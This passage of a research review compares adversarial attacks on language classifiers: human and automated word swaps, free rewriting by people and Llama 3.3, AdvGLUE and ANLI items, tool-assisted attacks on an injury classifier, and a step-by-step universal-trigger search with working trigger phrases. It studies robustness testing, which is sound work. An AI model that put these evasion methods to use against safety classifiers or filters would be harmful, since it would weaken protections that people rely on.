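| PSO | Flock-like search with HowNet words | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
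| BAE | Words from a language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Words from a language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| Unaltered reviews | None | 88.8% | 21.4% | not applicable |

Overall, readers gave 71.86% of the altered reviews their original label. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put the other 28.14% in the wrong class. But readers also disagreed with the label on 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. The attacks would produce that increase if they reversed the sentiment of about 22% of the reviews while leaving them as clear as the originals, or if they made about 44% so unclear that readers had to guess.

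Readers' accuracy varied widely between attacks. For the first four in the table, readers did about as well as on unaltered reviews, and the small differences are not statistically significant. They did significantly worse on all three attacks that take words from a language model, and were close to guessing on BAE and CLARE. BAE's sentence filter evidently let through many words that fit the sentence but reversed its meaning. The result for PSO suggests that its high success rate came partly from HowNet substitutes that were not true synonyms.

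TextFooler did much better here than in the study by Morris and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because a review can lose details and become awkward while still sounding positive. An NLI label is easier to change than a sentiment label, and replacing "part" with "half" can be enough. Neither study asked people to judge altered NLI items, so TextFooler's good result on reviews is weak evidence that its SNLI and MNLI examples are valid.

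### How obvious the changes are

A clumsy sentence can still be a valid test. If readers agree that an awkward review is positive and the model classifies it as negative, the model has made a mistake. Whether readers suspect that a text was altered matters more when the text has to deceive them as well as the classifier, as a phishing email does.

In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers thought that a computer had altered 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the unaltered ones. The 60% figure may overstate how suspicious a typical attack looks, because the survey sampled texts evenly across levels of change, up to 40% of the words, and readers were more suspicious of heavily changed texts. The amount of change made no measurable difference to whether readers chose the original label, so the sampling doesn't affect the validity results.

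Readers' suspicion also depends on how researchers ask about it. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text without alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They collected 3,715 ratings of short film reviews, including versions altered by TextFooler, BAE, the genetic attack and an attack that makes typing errors. The average rating was 2.05 for the originals and 2.42 for the altered reviews, so readers generally leaned towards a human author for both.

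If only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of the altered reviews and 17% of the originals. If every score above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. The gap is ten points either way, much smaller than the 39 points in the earlier survey. The readers also disagreed with one another. Three people rated each of 315 reviews, and all three gave the same score for only 43.

The attacks also ranked differently in the two studies. In the graded study, BAE's reviews aroused the most suspicion of the four attacks, but in the earlier survey they aroused less than TextFooler's. Tonni and colleagues could not explain the reversal. In a smaller follow-up, they told readers that most of the reviews were computer-altered. The average suspicion score rose to 2.64 for the altered reviews and 2.42 for the originals. The originals then scored as high as the altered reviews had without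 the warning.

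## Studies that put human and automated adversaries side by side

When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints, its success rate fell below 15% on every dataset. Either few valid word swaps can fool a good classifier, or the algorithm is bad at finding them. People understand what they read, so they might find valid swaps that an algorithm misses. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) by giving people and four algorithms the same texts, target model and kind of edit.

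### People under an algorithm's rules

Forty-three workers on Mechanical Turk each tried to change a RoBERTa model's prediction for four film reviews from IMDb. They could replace single words but not add or remove any, and were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. The interface coloured the words that mattered most to the prediction and showed the model's new confidence after each round of changes. Workers had to complete at least 15 rounds before moving on to the next review.

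Mozes and colleagues dropped two submissions because of technical errors, which left 170 reviews. They ran TextFooler, BAE, a faster version of the genetic attack, and Zang and colleagues' particle swarm attack (PSO) on the same reviews. New readers then rated the sentiment of each altered review from 1 to 5, and other readers rated how natural it sounded.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Both (approximate) | Queries per success | More grammatical errors than the original |
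|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 | 92.4% |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 | 56.5% |

The "both" column is the product of the two columns before it. It is approximate because the sentiment figures leave out reviews with an average rating of exactly 3. The query counts cover only successes that kept their sentiment.

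People found few valid swaps that the algorithms had missed. They fooled the model more often than BAE and the genetic attack did, but 42% of their successes changed the sentiment, so they rank last when only attacks that preserve it are counted. Mozes and colleagues conclude that human and automated examples are of similar quality because, among successful attacks, the two did not differ significantly in naturalness. That comparison covers only examples that kept their sentiment, so it excludes many more of the human successes than of the automated ones.

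As in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, TextFooler's altered reviews usually kept their sentiment, but not every swap was good. One review called a film one of the "dullest" the reviewer had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" and PSO changed it to "deepest", while a human worker chose "simplest" and also changed "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind". All three versions fooled the model. "Neatest" reverses the meaning of the sentence, yet readers gave TextFooler's version the lowest possible sentiment rating, presumably because the rest of the review was still scathing. Checking whether a long review keeps its sentiment is therefore a lenient test of validity.

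The word-swap rule also removes most of the freedom that ANLI's writers had to compose a whole hypothesis and try a different idea if the first one failed. Someone free to rewrite the review of the dull film might say that the highlight of the evening was finding the car afterwards, which is negative although it contains no negative word. Under the word-swap rule, they have to look for a substitute for "dullest", a task that suits an algorithm with a long list of synonyms and thousands of queries. The study therefore compares how well people and algorithms search for substitutes, and is only weak evidence about free writing.

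In the warm-up tasks, the same workers fooled the model 80% of the time when they wrote reviews from scratch and 86% of the time when they swapped words without having to preserve the meaning or grammar. In the main task, where they had to swap words and preserve the meaning, the rate fell to 49%, so the difficulty evidently came from preserving the meaning rather than from swapping words. The successes in the warm-up tasks were not checked, however, so some of those texts may have been invalid. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the lower rate, because language-processing researchers who tried the main task succeeded even less often than the crowdworkers.

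People's clearest advantage is that they use fewer queries, but the figure of 10.9 excludes the queries needed to colour the words. The interface measured each word's importance by replacing it with an unknown token and running the model again, so colouring a 200-word review takes about 200 queries. Including these would bring people much closer to BAE and TextFooler, which also have to rank the words. People were also slow, taking an average of 111 minutes over the four reviews. Mozes and colleagues suggest limiting the algorithms to as many queries as people use. TextFooler would do badly under such a limit because it would use ten queries just to measure the importance of the first few words.

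### How people choose their words

A follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), compared the swaps themselves, using only examples that kept their sentiment.

Algorithms tend to replace common words with rare ones, such as "annoying" with "galling". The follow-up measures this by the difference in log frequency, counting how often each word occurs in the model's training data:

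Δ = ln(frequency of the old word) − ln(frequency of the new word)

The average Δ was 0.6 for people and 2.5 for TextFooler, which means the word people removed was typically about 1.8 times (e^0.6) as common as its replacement, and the word TextFooler removed was about 12 times (e^2.5) as common. The genetic attack (a factor of 4.5), BAE (7.4) and PSO (11) fell in between. Some of the algorithms' successes may therefore depend on words the model has rarely seen, which is less likely for the human examples.

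People's substitutes were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of TextFooler, BAE or PSO, and about as close as those of the genetic attack, judging by the distance between word vectors. But people's successful examples used more distant substitutes than their failed ones (0.52 against 0.44), while the gap was small or absent for the algorithms. People had to move further from the original meaning to fool the model, which may be why so many of their successes lost the original sentiment.

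Roughly 23% of the words people replaced expressed a sentiment, and 21% of the words they put in did too. The figures were 20% and 14% for TextFooler, and 17% and 4% for BAE. People thus tended to exchange one sentiment word for another, while BAE often replaced a sentiment word with a neutral one.

The coloured words were only loosely related to what people did. Examples in which people had replaced more important words succeeded somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26), but people did not start with the important words (−0.05). On average, the model's confidence changed most in the early rounds and much less after the sixth, so the later rounds that the task required probably contributed little. These patterns all come from 170 informal reviews, and the data include no information about the workers' language skills.

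### Rewriting whole statements

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (October 2026), Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues had human attackers compete with Llama 3.3. Both could rewrite the text freely, within limits on length and meaning.

The target was a classifier built on ModernBERT and trained to tell true personal stories from invented ones. People wrote the true stories about memorable events in their lives, and other people made up the invented ones from short summaries of such events. The classifier labelled 78% of test statements correctly. The experiment used only statements that it had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, so that no attack could succeed just by changing a borderline prediction.

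Each of 330 people received one statement, and Llama received 330. Both had the same instructions and up to ten attempts per statement, and received the classifier's verdict and confidence after each attempt. The sequence ended when an attempt changed the verdict. Pfründer and colleagues then excluded 37 people who had failed attention checks and 52 of Llama's sequences that contained a text that was too short.

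Another 349 people rated, from 1 to 5, how realistically each statement followed from a summary of the original. The average was 3.56 for the originals, 3.66 for Llama's rewrites and 3.15 for the human rewrites. The researchers therefore removed the lowest-rated human rewrites, 70 in total, until there was no longer strong evidence that the ratings of the rest differed from those of the originals. This left 501 sequences, 223 by people and 278 by Llama.

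| Goal | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a true statement look deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Make a deceptive statement look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Both goals together | 52.5% | 54.0% |

People and Llama had almost the same overall success rate, but people did equally well in both directions, while Llama's success depended almost entirely on which direction was the goal.

If the 70 excluded rewrites count as failures for straying too far from the original, the overall human success rate falls to 117 of 293, or 40%. But the exclusions can't explain people's lead in making truths look deceptive. Even if all 70 had been failed attempts at that goal, the human rate for it would still have been about 30%.

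Readers' sentiment ratings in the 2021 study suggest that human examples stayed valid less often than automated ones, although Pfründer and colleagues describe that study as finding the opposite. In their own experiment, readers also objected more to the human versions.

In the first experiment, people needed far fewer queries than the algorithms, but in the second they took an average of 4.5 attempts to achieve their largest effect on the classifier's confidence, compared with 3.0 for Llama. A language model can propose a complete new version at each attempt, whereas the word-swapping attacks use most of their queries to test individual words.

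Much of Llama's success with deceptive statements came from paraphrasing alone. In a control experiment, Pfründer and colleagues asked it to paraphrase the statements without mentioning deception. A single neutral paraphrase made 35.4% of deceptive statements look true to the classifier, about two-thirds of the 53.8% that Llama achieved at its first attempt when asked to fool it. Neither instruction worked on true statements at the first attempt (0.8% and 0%). Some of the effect may also be regression to the mean, because the classifier was unusually confident about these statements and almost any new version would tend to get a less extreme score.

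People made different changes depending on the goal. The share of words about thinking rose by 1.9 percentage points when they disguised a truth as a lie and fell by 0.9 points when they disguised a lie as a truth. In Llama's rewrites, it fell in both cases. One participant wrote that a neighbour "dropped dead" instead of "passed away", hoping that a callous tone would suggest a liar. Another removed details such as the food mentioned in the story.

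Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working idea of what lies sound like, but an experiment with one classifier can't support a conclusion that broad. On four other collections of true and deceptive statements, the classifier's accuracy was only 51% to 59%. It had mostly learned the habits of people who invent stories for this dataset, so people may not need to understand lies in general to fool it.

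Human attacks also did damage that would be harder to repair. The classifier's accuracy was about the same after both kinds of attack (48% for people and 46% for Llama), but it ranked the statements less well after the human ones. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher "truthful" score than a randomly chosen deceptive one, was 0.59 after human attacks and 0.77 after Llama's, where 0.5 is chance. Most of Llama's rewritten lies scored above the 50% cut-off, but true statements still tended to score higher, so a stricter cut-off would have caught many of the lies. Llama's rewrites were also easy to recognise. A simple classifier that used 30 linguistic features distinguished them from the originals with 100% accuracy on the test texts, compared with 70% for human rewrites.

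### ANLI items in a benchmark of automated attacks

Neither experiment includes free writing like that used to create ANLI. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) combines some of ANLI's items with automatically altered texts in one benchmark, AdvGLUE. It contains adversarial versions of five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Its 4,978 test items come from 14 attack methods.

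Four of these methods count as "human-crafted", a broad category. Two fill in templates that experts wrote, and a third reuses the distracting sentences from Jia and Liang's work on SQuAD. Only the 193 ANLI items come from people who wrote new sentences to fool a live model.

Wang and colleagues put most of the automatically altered texts through several filters. They kept a text only if it fooled all three target models (BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models), and dropped word-level examples with more than 15% of their words changed. Five people then labelled each remaining text, which entered the benchmark if at least four of them chose the original label.

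According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the automated examples either change the meaning or mislead people as well. The detailed figures don't support this. They show where the word-level examples dropped out, here for sentiment (SST-2) and for MNLI:

| What happened to the example | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Did not fool all three models | 61.5% | 41.4% |
| Changed too many words | 16.0% | 39.4% |
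| Fewer than four people agreed on a label | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| People agreed on a different label | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Entered the benchmark | 10.4% | 5.6% |

Most of the rejected examples never reached a human reader. Of those that did, people rejected 53% on SST-2 and 71% on MNLI. These are still high rates, but the test was a strict one. On ordinary MNLI items, the same pool of workers gave the right label 80.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least four right answers out of five would be:

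5 × 0.804⁴ × 0.196 + 0.804⁵ ≈ 0.75

A quarter of unaltered items would therefore fail too. Real mistakes cluster on difficult items, so the true share is probably smaller, but part of the 71% is due to the difficulty of the task rather than the attacks.

Wang and colleagues then trained models on the ordinary GLUE data and tested them on each kind of example. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the tasks that each method covers:

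| Kind of example | Items | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 431 | 42.0 | 56.5 | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| Typing errors | 933 | 32.0 | 57.2 | 67.6 | 74.9 |
| BERT-Attack | 324 | 45.2 | 60.5 | 73.5 | 68.0 |
| PSO | 496 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| Several word-level methods combined | 362 | 33.9 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| Changed sentence structure | 672 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 63.8 | 57.4 |
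| Added distractions | 1,013 | 24.2 | 41.9 | 49.1 | 47.2 |
| Expert templates (CheckList) | 303 | 16.3 | 37.8 | 45.6 | 45.1 |
| Expert templates (StressTest) | 194 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 39.7 | 52.1 |
| ANLI | 193 | 13.5 | 16.6 | 26.9 | 22.8 |
| Distracting sentences from SQuAD | 57 | 10.5 | 35.1 | 43.9 | 54.4 |

Three of these four models have their lowest score on ANLI, and BERT has its second lowest there. Wang and colleagues say that models are most vulnerable to the human-crafted examples. But the human-written and automated examples entered the benchmark in different ways, so these scores alone don't show that people write harder examples than algorithms do.

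The largest difference is AdvGLUE's transfer filter, which removes texts that don't also fool the other target models. If an attack on BERT produces 100 successful texts and only 40 also fool both RoBERTa targets, AdvGLUE drops the other 60, including many that a new model would have got right. The remaining 40 are harder than the attack's typical output. ANLI didn't use this filter, and each of its items only had to fool the model its writer was facing. The filter therefore makes the automated attacks look harder relative to ANLI than they are, so it can't explain why ANLI's scores are lower.

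Other differences work against ANLI:

- The automated attacks started from ordinary GLUE items that the targets had classified correctly, and could change only a little. ANLI's writers could make the inference itself difficult.
- ANLI's passages come from different sources than MNLI's, and the models had no ANLI training data, so some of the errors may reflect unfamiliar material.
- ANLI's labels needed less agreement than the four votes out of five that AdvGLUE required, so more of them may be debatable.
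- ANLI has three labels, so guessing would score 33%. Most of the other rows include tasks with two labels, where guessing would score 50%.

For RoBERTa and DeBERTa, the gap of about 40 points between ANLI and the word-swapping attacks is too large to be due to chance, even with only 193 items. This benchmark cannot show how much of the gap comes from having human writers. A fairer test would give both methods the same contexts, apply the same label check, and either require every example to fool several models or drop that requirement for all of them.

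### Tools that suggest edits to people

Since algorithms can test many edits and people can judge whether a text still makes sense, several researchers have tried combining the two. In an early example, *A Visual Analytics Framework for Adversarial Text Generation* (Laughlin, Collins and colleagues, 2019), a genetic attack swaps words until the target model gives the wrong answer. A person then repairs the text in a dashboard that highlights doubtful swaps and suggests alternatives, and can check whether the repaired text still fools the model.

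You and Lowd (2022), in *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, designed an experiment to compare four ways of dividing the work:

- **Auto:** the algorithm makes the example and the person only rates it.
- **Manual:** the person works alone and sees only the model's prediction.
- **Select:** the algorithm picks up to five important words and offers substitutes, and the person chooses among them or types another word.
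- **Saliency:** the person edits freely while the interface colours the words that matter most.

One sentence described a road trip with "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink". The algorithm correctly found that the brand name mattered to the prediction, but replaced "Blue" with "disconsolate". A person working from the same hint wrote "Pabst cheap beer". Both versions changed the prediction from positive to negative with almost the same confidence, but only the person's makes sense.

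In a pilot with 532 examples, people with an algorithm's help succeeded about as often as the algorithm alone, and unaided people succeeded least often. Examples that people made, with or without the algorithm's help, also scored higher for grammar and plausibility than the algorithm's own. These results are only suggestive, because You and Lowd made and rated the examples themselves. The full study with outside participants had not begun when they published.

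*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence. The researchers, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had built a classifier to detect when a character is injured in the next sentence of a story. They timed how long paid contractors took, with and without a tool, to write a story excerpt in which someone gets hurt but which the classifier rates as almost certainly safe, with an injury score below 0.05.

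Unlike the workers in the word-swap study, the contractors could write anything they liked. The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the injury score, and clicking on a word opened a list of replacements. A separate language model proposed words that would fit the gap, and the tool sorted them by how much each would lower the score. The tool did the same search as a word-swapping attack, but a person decided which suggestions to accept.

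| Target | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| Classifier trained on earlier attacks | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The figures are average times per adversarial example, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The tool cut the average time by about 35% against the original classifier and 41% against the harder target. Contractors also said the task was much more frustrating without the tool.

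A text needed a low injury score, and other people also had to agree that it described an injury. In the training data, they agreed for 46% of the examples that contractors had written by hand and 62% of those made with the tool. In the later test set, also made with the tool, they agreed for 84%. The tool may have helped, but Ziegler and colleagues collected these sets at different times and against different classifiers, and the contractors had gained experience in between.

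The same project also tried a fully automatic method, in which GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples and the researchers kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted as safe. People found an injury in only 21% of the paraphrases in the training data, presumably because many of those the classifier accepted really were safe. But there were 12,514 paraphrases, so about 2,600 described an injury, compared with about 690 of the 1,492 handwritten examples. However, each handwritten example could yield several paraphrases, so the larger set contains fewer distinct ideas than its size suggests.

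## Which weaknesses the errors point to

An adversarial example shows that a model made a mistake, but repairing the model also requires knowing what kind of mistake it was. Linguists have tried to identify the kinds of mistakes models make on ANLI's human-written examples by sorting the examples according to the reasoning each one requires. For automated attacks, the main clue is the edit the attack made to the text.

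### Types of inference in ANLI

The linguist who reviewed 500 development items per round for Nie and colleagues gave each item at least one of six tags:

- **Numerical:** numbers, dates and ages.
- **Reference:** who or what a pronoun or name refers to.
- **Standard:** negation, "and" and "or", comparisons, cause and effect.
- **Lexical:** synonyms, antonyms and other word meanings.
- **Tricky:** wordplay, rearranged sentences and what a writer implies without stating it.
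- **Reasoning:** facts from outside the passage, such as that Rwanda has no coast.

One round 1 passage describes the career of Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican newspaper editor, "prior to his assassination". The hypothesis is "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The label is entailment, but the model predicted neutral. The item is tagged lexical because the reader must connect "assassination" with "laid waste", standard because "laid waste" is an idiom, and tricky because the passage presupposes that somebody killed him.

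Another passage calls the German industrialist Eduard Schulte "one of the first" to warn the Allies about the Holocaust, while the hypothesis calls him the only one. The writer's label was contradiction, and the model predicted neutral. The item counts as tricky because "one of the first" implies that there were others, and as numerical because "first" is an ordinal number. It involves no arithmetic, so the numerical share doesn't measure how often models failed at calculation.

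Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, extended the work to all 3,200 development items. They used 40 finer tags, which separate dates from ages, for example, or idioms from negation. Their main annotator applied a tag only if a person would need that kind of inference to reach the label. A date in the hypothesis doesn't count unless the label depends on it. The two studies compare as follows:

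| Type | 500 items: round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All items: round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 38% | 32% | 10% | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Reference | 13% | 20% | 18% | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Standard | 18% | 21% | 27% | under "basic" | under "basic" | under "basic" |
| Lexical | 13% | 21% | 27% | under "basic" | under "basic" | under "basic" |
| Basic (standard and lexical) | not given | not given | not given | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
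| Tricky | 22% | 20% | 27% | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning | 53% | 59% | 63% | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

For round 3, Nie and colleagues' text gives 17% for numerical inference and 31% for lexical, which doesn't match their table. The averages in the table fit 10% for numerical and 31% for lexical, so the text and the table probably contain one error each. The full count suggests that the numerical share fell by about half, less steeply than the table for 500 items implies.

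The tags also depend on who applies them. For the 2020 version of their study, Williams and colleagues had a second expert tag 200 of the items, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For numerical inference, the two experts agreed on 85.9% of items (κ = 0.68). For reasoning from outside knowledge, they agreed on 60.8% (κ = 0.16), compared with about 53% expected by chance. The finding that over half of the items need outside knowledge therefore depends largely on one person's idea of what counts as outside knowledge.

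### What the shares leave out

The table may show models learning to handle numbers. Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen. Writers discover that the first model makes mistakes with numbers, the next model trains on their examples, and it then makes fewer of those mistakes. But they also point out that the opening lines of Wikipedia articles are full of dates, and round 3 added other kinds of text, so the change in text may also explain the pattern.

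Their figures make it possible to separate the two explanations. In the 2022 version, Williams and colleagues report a numerical tag for 39.7% of the Wikipedia items, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to articles and 3.5% for fiction. Wikipedia supplied all 2,000 development items in rounds 1 and 2 and 200 of the 1,200 in round 3. The number of numerical items from Wikipedia is therefore about:

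- all rounds: 39.7% of 2,200 = 873
- rounds 1 and 2: 408 + 385 = 793
- round 3: 873 − 793 = 80

That is 80 out of 200, or 40%, so on Wikipedia passages numbers made up almost exactly the same share of the writers' successes in the last round as in round 1. The overall share fell because of the new passages.

The models may still have improved with numbers. On Wikipedia passages, the verified error rate fell from 18.33% of attempts to 6.92%, so numerical errors also became rarer, though no faster than errors in general. Part of that fall may be due to the higher limit on tries.

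More generally, the share of errors that belong to type k depends on two quantities, the share of attempts that writers devote to it (aₖ) and the model's error rate on those attempts (rₖ):

share of errors = aₖ·rₖ / (a₁·r₁ + a₂·r₂ + …)

Suppose 80 of 100 attempts involve numbers and the model gets 5% of them wrong, while the other 20 involve idioms and it gets 20% of those wrong. Each type produces four errors, although the model's error rate is four times higher on idioms. To calculate the error rates, someone would also have to tag the attempts that the model got right. ANLI keeps those attempts in its training set, but the linguists tagged only the development sets.

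### How models score on each type

Testing other models on the tagged items avoids part of this problem, because it no longer matters how many items of each type there are. Williams and colleagues tested eight models: one target model from each round and five others trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI itself. Instead of error rates, they report the average probability that a model gave to the correct label. These are the results for ALBERT-XXLarge, the strongest of the eight:

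| Type | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Basic | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Reference | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Tricky | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Numerical items score highest overall (last column) because about 39% of them are from round 1, the easiest round, compared with 24% of the basic items. They don't score highest within round 1 or round 3. The low score for tricky items is more convincing, since it appears in every round. In round 3, though, RoBERTa-Large and BART-Large both did better on tricky items than on any other type.

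The target models' scores on their own rounds don't show where those models are weak, because each item had to fool the target to be included. BERT, for example, scored 0.10 to 0.13 on every type in round 1.

Among the common fine-grained types, models had the most trouble with outside facts, working out which expressions refer to the same thing, negation and rearranged sentences. They also struggled with rarer types such as counting and idioms. Williams and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rare types were hard in themselves or merely scarce in the training data, because it wasn't tagged.

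### What a one-word change isolates

A tag describes what a person needs to solve an item, which may not be what the model got wrong. The person who wrote the Mora García item guessed that the model hadn't recognised the phrase "laid waste". Replacing the phrase with "killed" and running the model again would test this guess. If the model then chose entailment, the phrase was the problem. If it still chose neutral, the cause would be something else, perhaps a failure to infer from "assassination" that another person was involved.

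Each successful automated attack produces such a pair, the original text and the altered version. For example, when changing "film" to "films" reversed BERT's classification of a review, the added "s" was the only possible cause.

The cause of an error is harder to identify when an attack changes several words. TextFooler changed about three words in a typical short review, and perhaps only two of them mattered, or only the combination did. Running the model on all 2³ − 2 = 6 partly altered versions would show which changes were needed. In a typical long review, TextFooler changed 13 words, so there would be 8,190 versions to run.

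Even when two texts differ by only one word, comparing them doesn't reveal why that word changes the model's prediction. A substitute may fool the model because it is rare, has slightly different connotations or appeared mostly with one label in the training data. One pair also doesn't show that the same swap would work in another sentence, so teaching BERT to handle "films" might fix its error on only one review.

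### One phrase for every text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for words that would work in any sentence. A universal trigger is a fixed word or short phrase that pushes a model towards a chosen wrong label when someone adds it to the start or end of a text. The search minimises an average over many texts:

average loss of trigger t = average over texts x of L( ỹ, f(t followed by x) )

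Here ỹ is the label that the attacker wants, f is the model, and the loss L falls as the probability of ỹ rises.

Averaging the loss across texts changes which words the search selects. Suppose one word lowers the loss by 2.0 on one text but raises it by 0.5 on each of three others, an average change of −0.125. A second word lowers the loss by 0.4 on each of the four texts. An attack on the first text alone would select the first word, but a universal search selects the second, which reflects a more general behavior of the model.

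The search uses HotFlip's gradient estimate and works as follows for a three-word trigger:

1. Put "the the the" in front of every text in a batch.
2. Calculate the average gradient of the loss at each of the three positions.
3. Use the gradient to estimate how much each word in the vocabulary would lower the loss, and shortlist the best 20.
4. Run the model with the shortlisted words and keep whichever gives the lowest actual loss.
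5. Repeat for the other positions and further batches until the trigger stops improving.

For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues barred words that express a sentiment, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review might change its meaning. The search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered a small neural network's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were more effective. One word reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

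On SNLI, a single word in front of the hypothesis was usually enough. The table shows how often the Decomposable Attention model, a small NLI network that predates BERT, chose each label:

| Correct label | Added word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.46% | 8.58% | 1.96% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.15% | 0.42% | 99.43% |
| Entailment | sad | 0.50% | 94.19% | 5.31% |
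| Entailment | championship | 0.06% | 98.40% | 1.54% |
| Neutral | none | 11.68% | 79.71% | 8.61% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.01% | 8.45% | 91.54% |
| Contradiction | none | 5.10% | 10.10% | 84.80% |
| Contradiction | impress | 0.22% | 35.99% | 63.79% |

These figures somewhat overstate the number of mistakes because they don't account for cases where the added word changes the right answer. For example, adding "sad" to the start of the hypothesis "People are outdoors" makes it a claim about sad people, so neutral is correct unless the caption mentions their mood. Errors caused by "championship" are harder to justify this way, because the word makes most sentences ungrammatical without giving them a clear new meaning. With either word, a model that infers how the hypothesis relates to the caption should not give nearly the same answer to thousands of different pairs because they share one word.

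### From trigger words to training data

To find out why the triggers affected the model so strongly, Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI's hypotheses by PMI, the measure that Gururangan and colleagues had used to find words that give away a label. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction. "Nothing", "cats" and "sleeping" were all above the 99.9th percentile, and "joyously", a trigger for neutral, was at the 99.78th.

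They then reversed the experiment by taking words with a high PMI for contradiction and adding them to entailed hypotheses without any search. Accuracy on these fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". This is stronger evidence than the ranking, because training-data statistics had predicted which words would fool the model. "Tv" doesn't contradict anything, so its meaning can't explain the result.

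The triggers barely worked on contradictions. The best five words lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points, and hardly any predictions changed to entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that word overlap is the models' main cue for entailment. One fixed word can't increase the overlap for every pair, so a universal trigger can't exploit that cue. The attack's failure is therefore poor evidence that the models understood contradictions.

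Word statistics explain much less in question answering. For SQuAD, a trigger is a string of words that contains the attacker's chosen answer and is placed before the paragraph. For questions that begin with "where", a trigger containing "new york" made BiDAF give that answer 46.7% of the time. "New york" alone succeeded 16.9% of the time, so the surrounding words mattered. But when Wallace and colleagues built triggers from words that typically surround answers to "where" questions, the best one they found succeeded only 19.9% of the time.

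Cutting each question down to its first word pointed to a better explanation. When the question was only "where?", BiDAF answered "new york" every time, and the triggers for "who" and "when" also worked every time. The model evidently selected text of the right type, such as a place or a date, and made only partial use of the rest of the question to choose between candidates.

### Triggers that read like English

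Phrases such as "zoning tapping fiennes" are easy to spot, so later work has looked for more natural ones. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that fool classifiers and appear natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) adds two rules to the 2019 search. The words must follow a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and the search penalises phrases to which the language model GPT-2 assigns a low probability.

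Arockiaraj and colleagues' best trigger for positive film reviews lowered accuracy from 0.91 to 0.04, and their best trigger for negative reviews lowered it from 0.89 to 0.12. These results are less impressive than they look next to the 2019 results, because the triggers could include sentiment words. A reader who sees one of these triggers, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", at the start of a review might well call the review negative, or at least mixed.

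Their simpler comparisons support this doubt. Adding "bad bad bad" to the start of positive reviews lowered accuracy to 0.38. Three words chosen by random sampling, "pointless sooooo lifeless", lowered it to 0.11, close to the 0.09 that the original gradient search achieved under the same permissive rules. A sentiment classifier that reacts to strongly negative words is partly working as intended. The results suggest that three words can outweigh the rest of a review, but counting the errors would require readers to label the altered reviews.

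### What each search can miss

Swapping synonyms can't make an item require a new fact or add a second step to the reasoning. For example, an ANLI writer fooled the round 2 model by turning a sentence about a navy base into a question about whether bases can move, which no synonym swap could do. Universal triggers have the same limitation, and the contradiction results suggest that they also miss cues that depend on how two texts relate.

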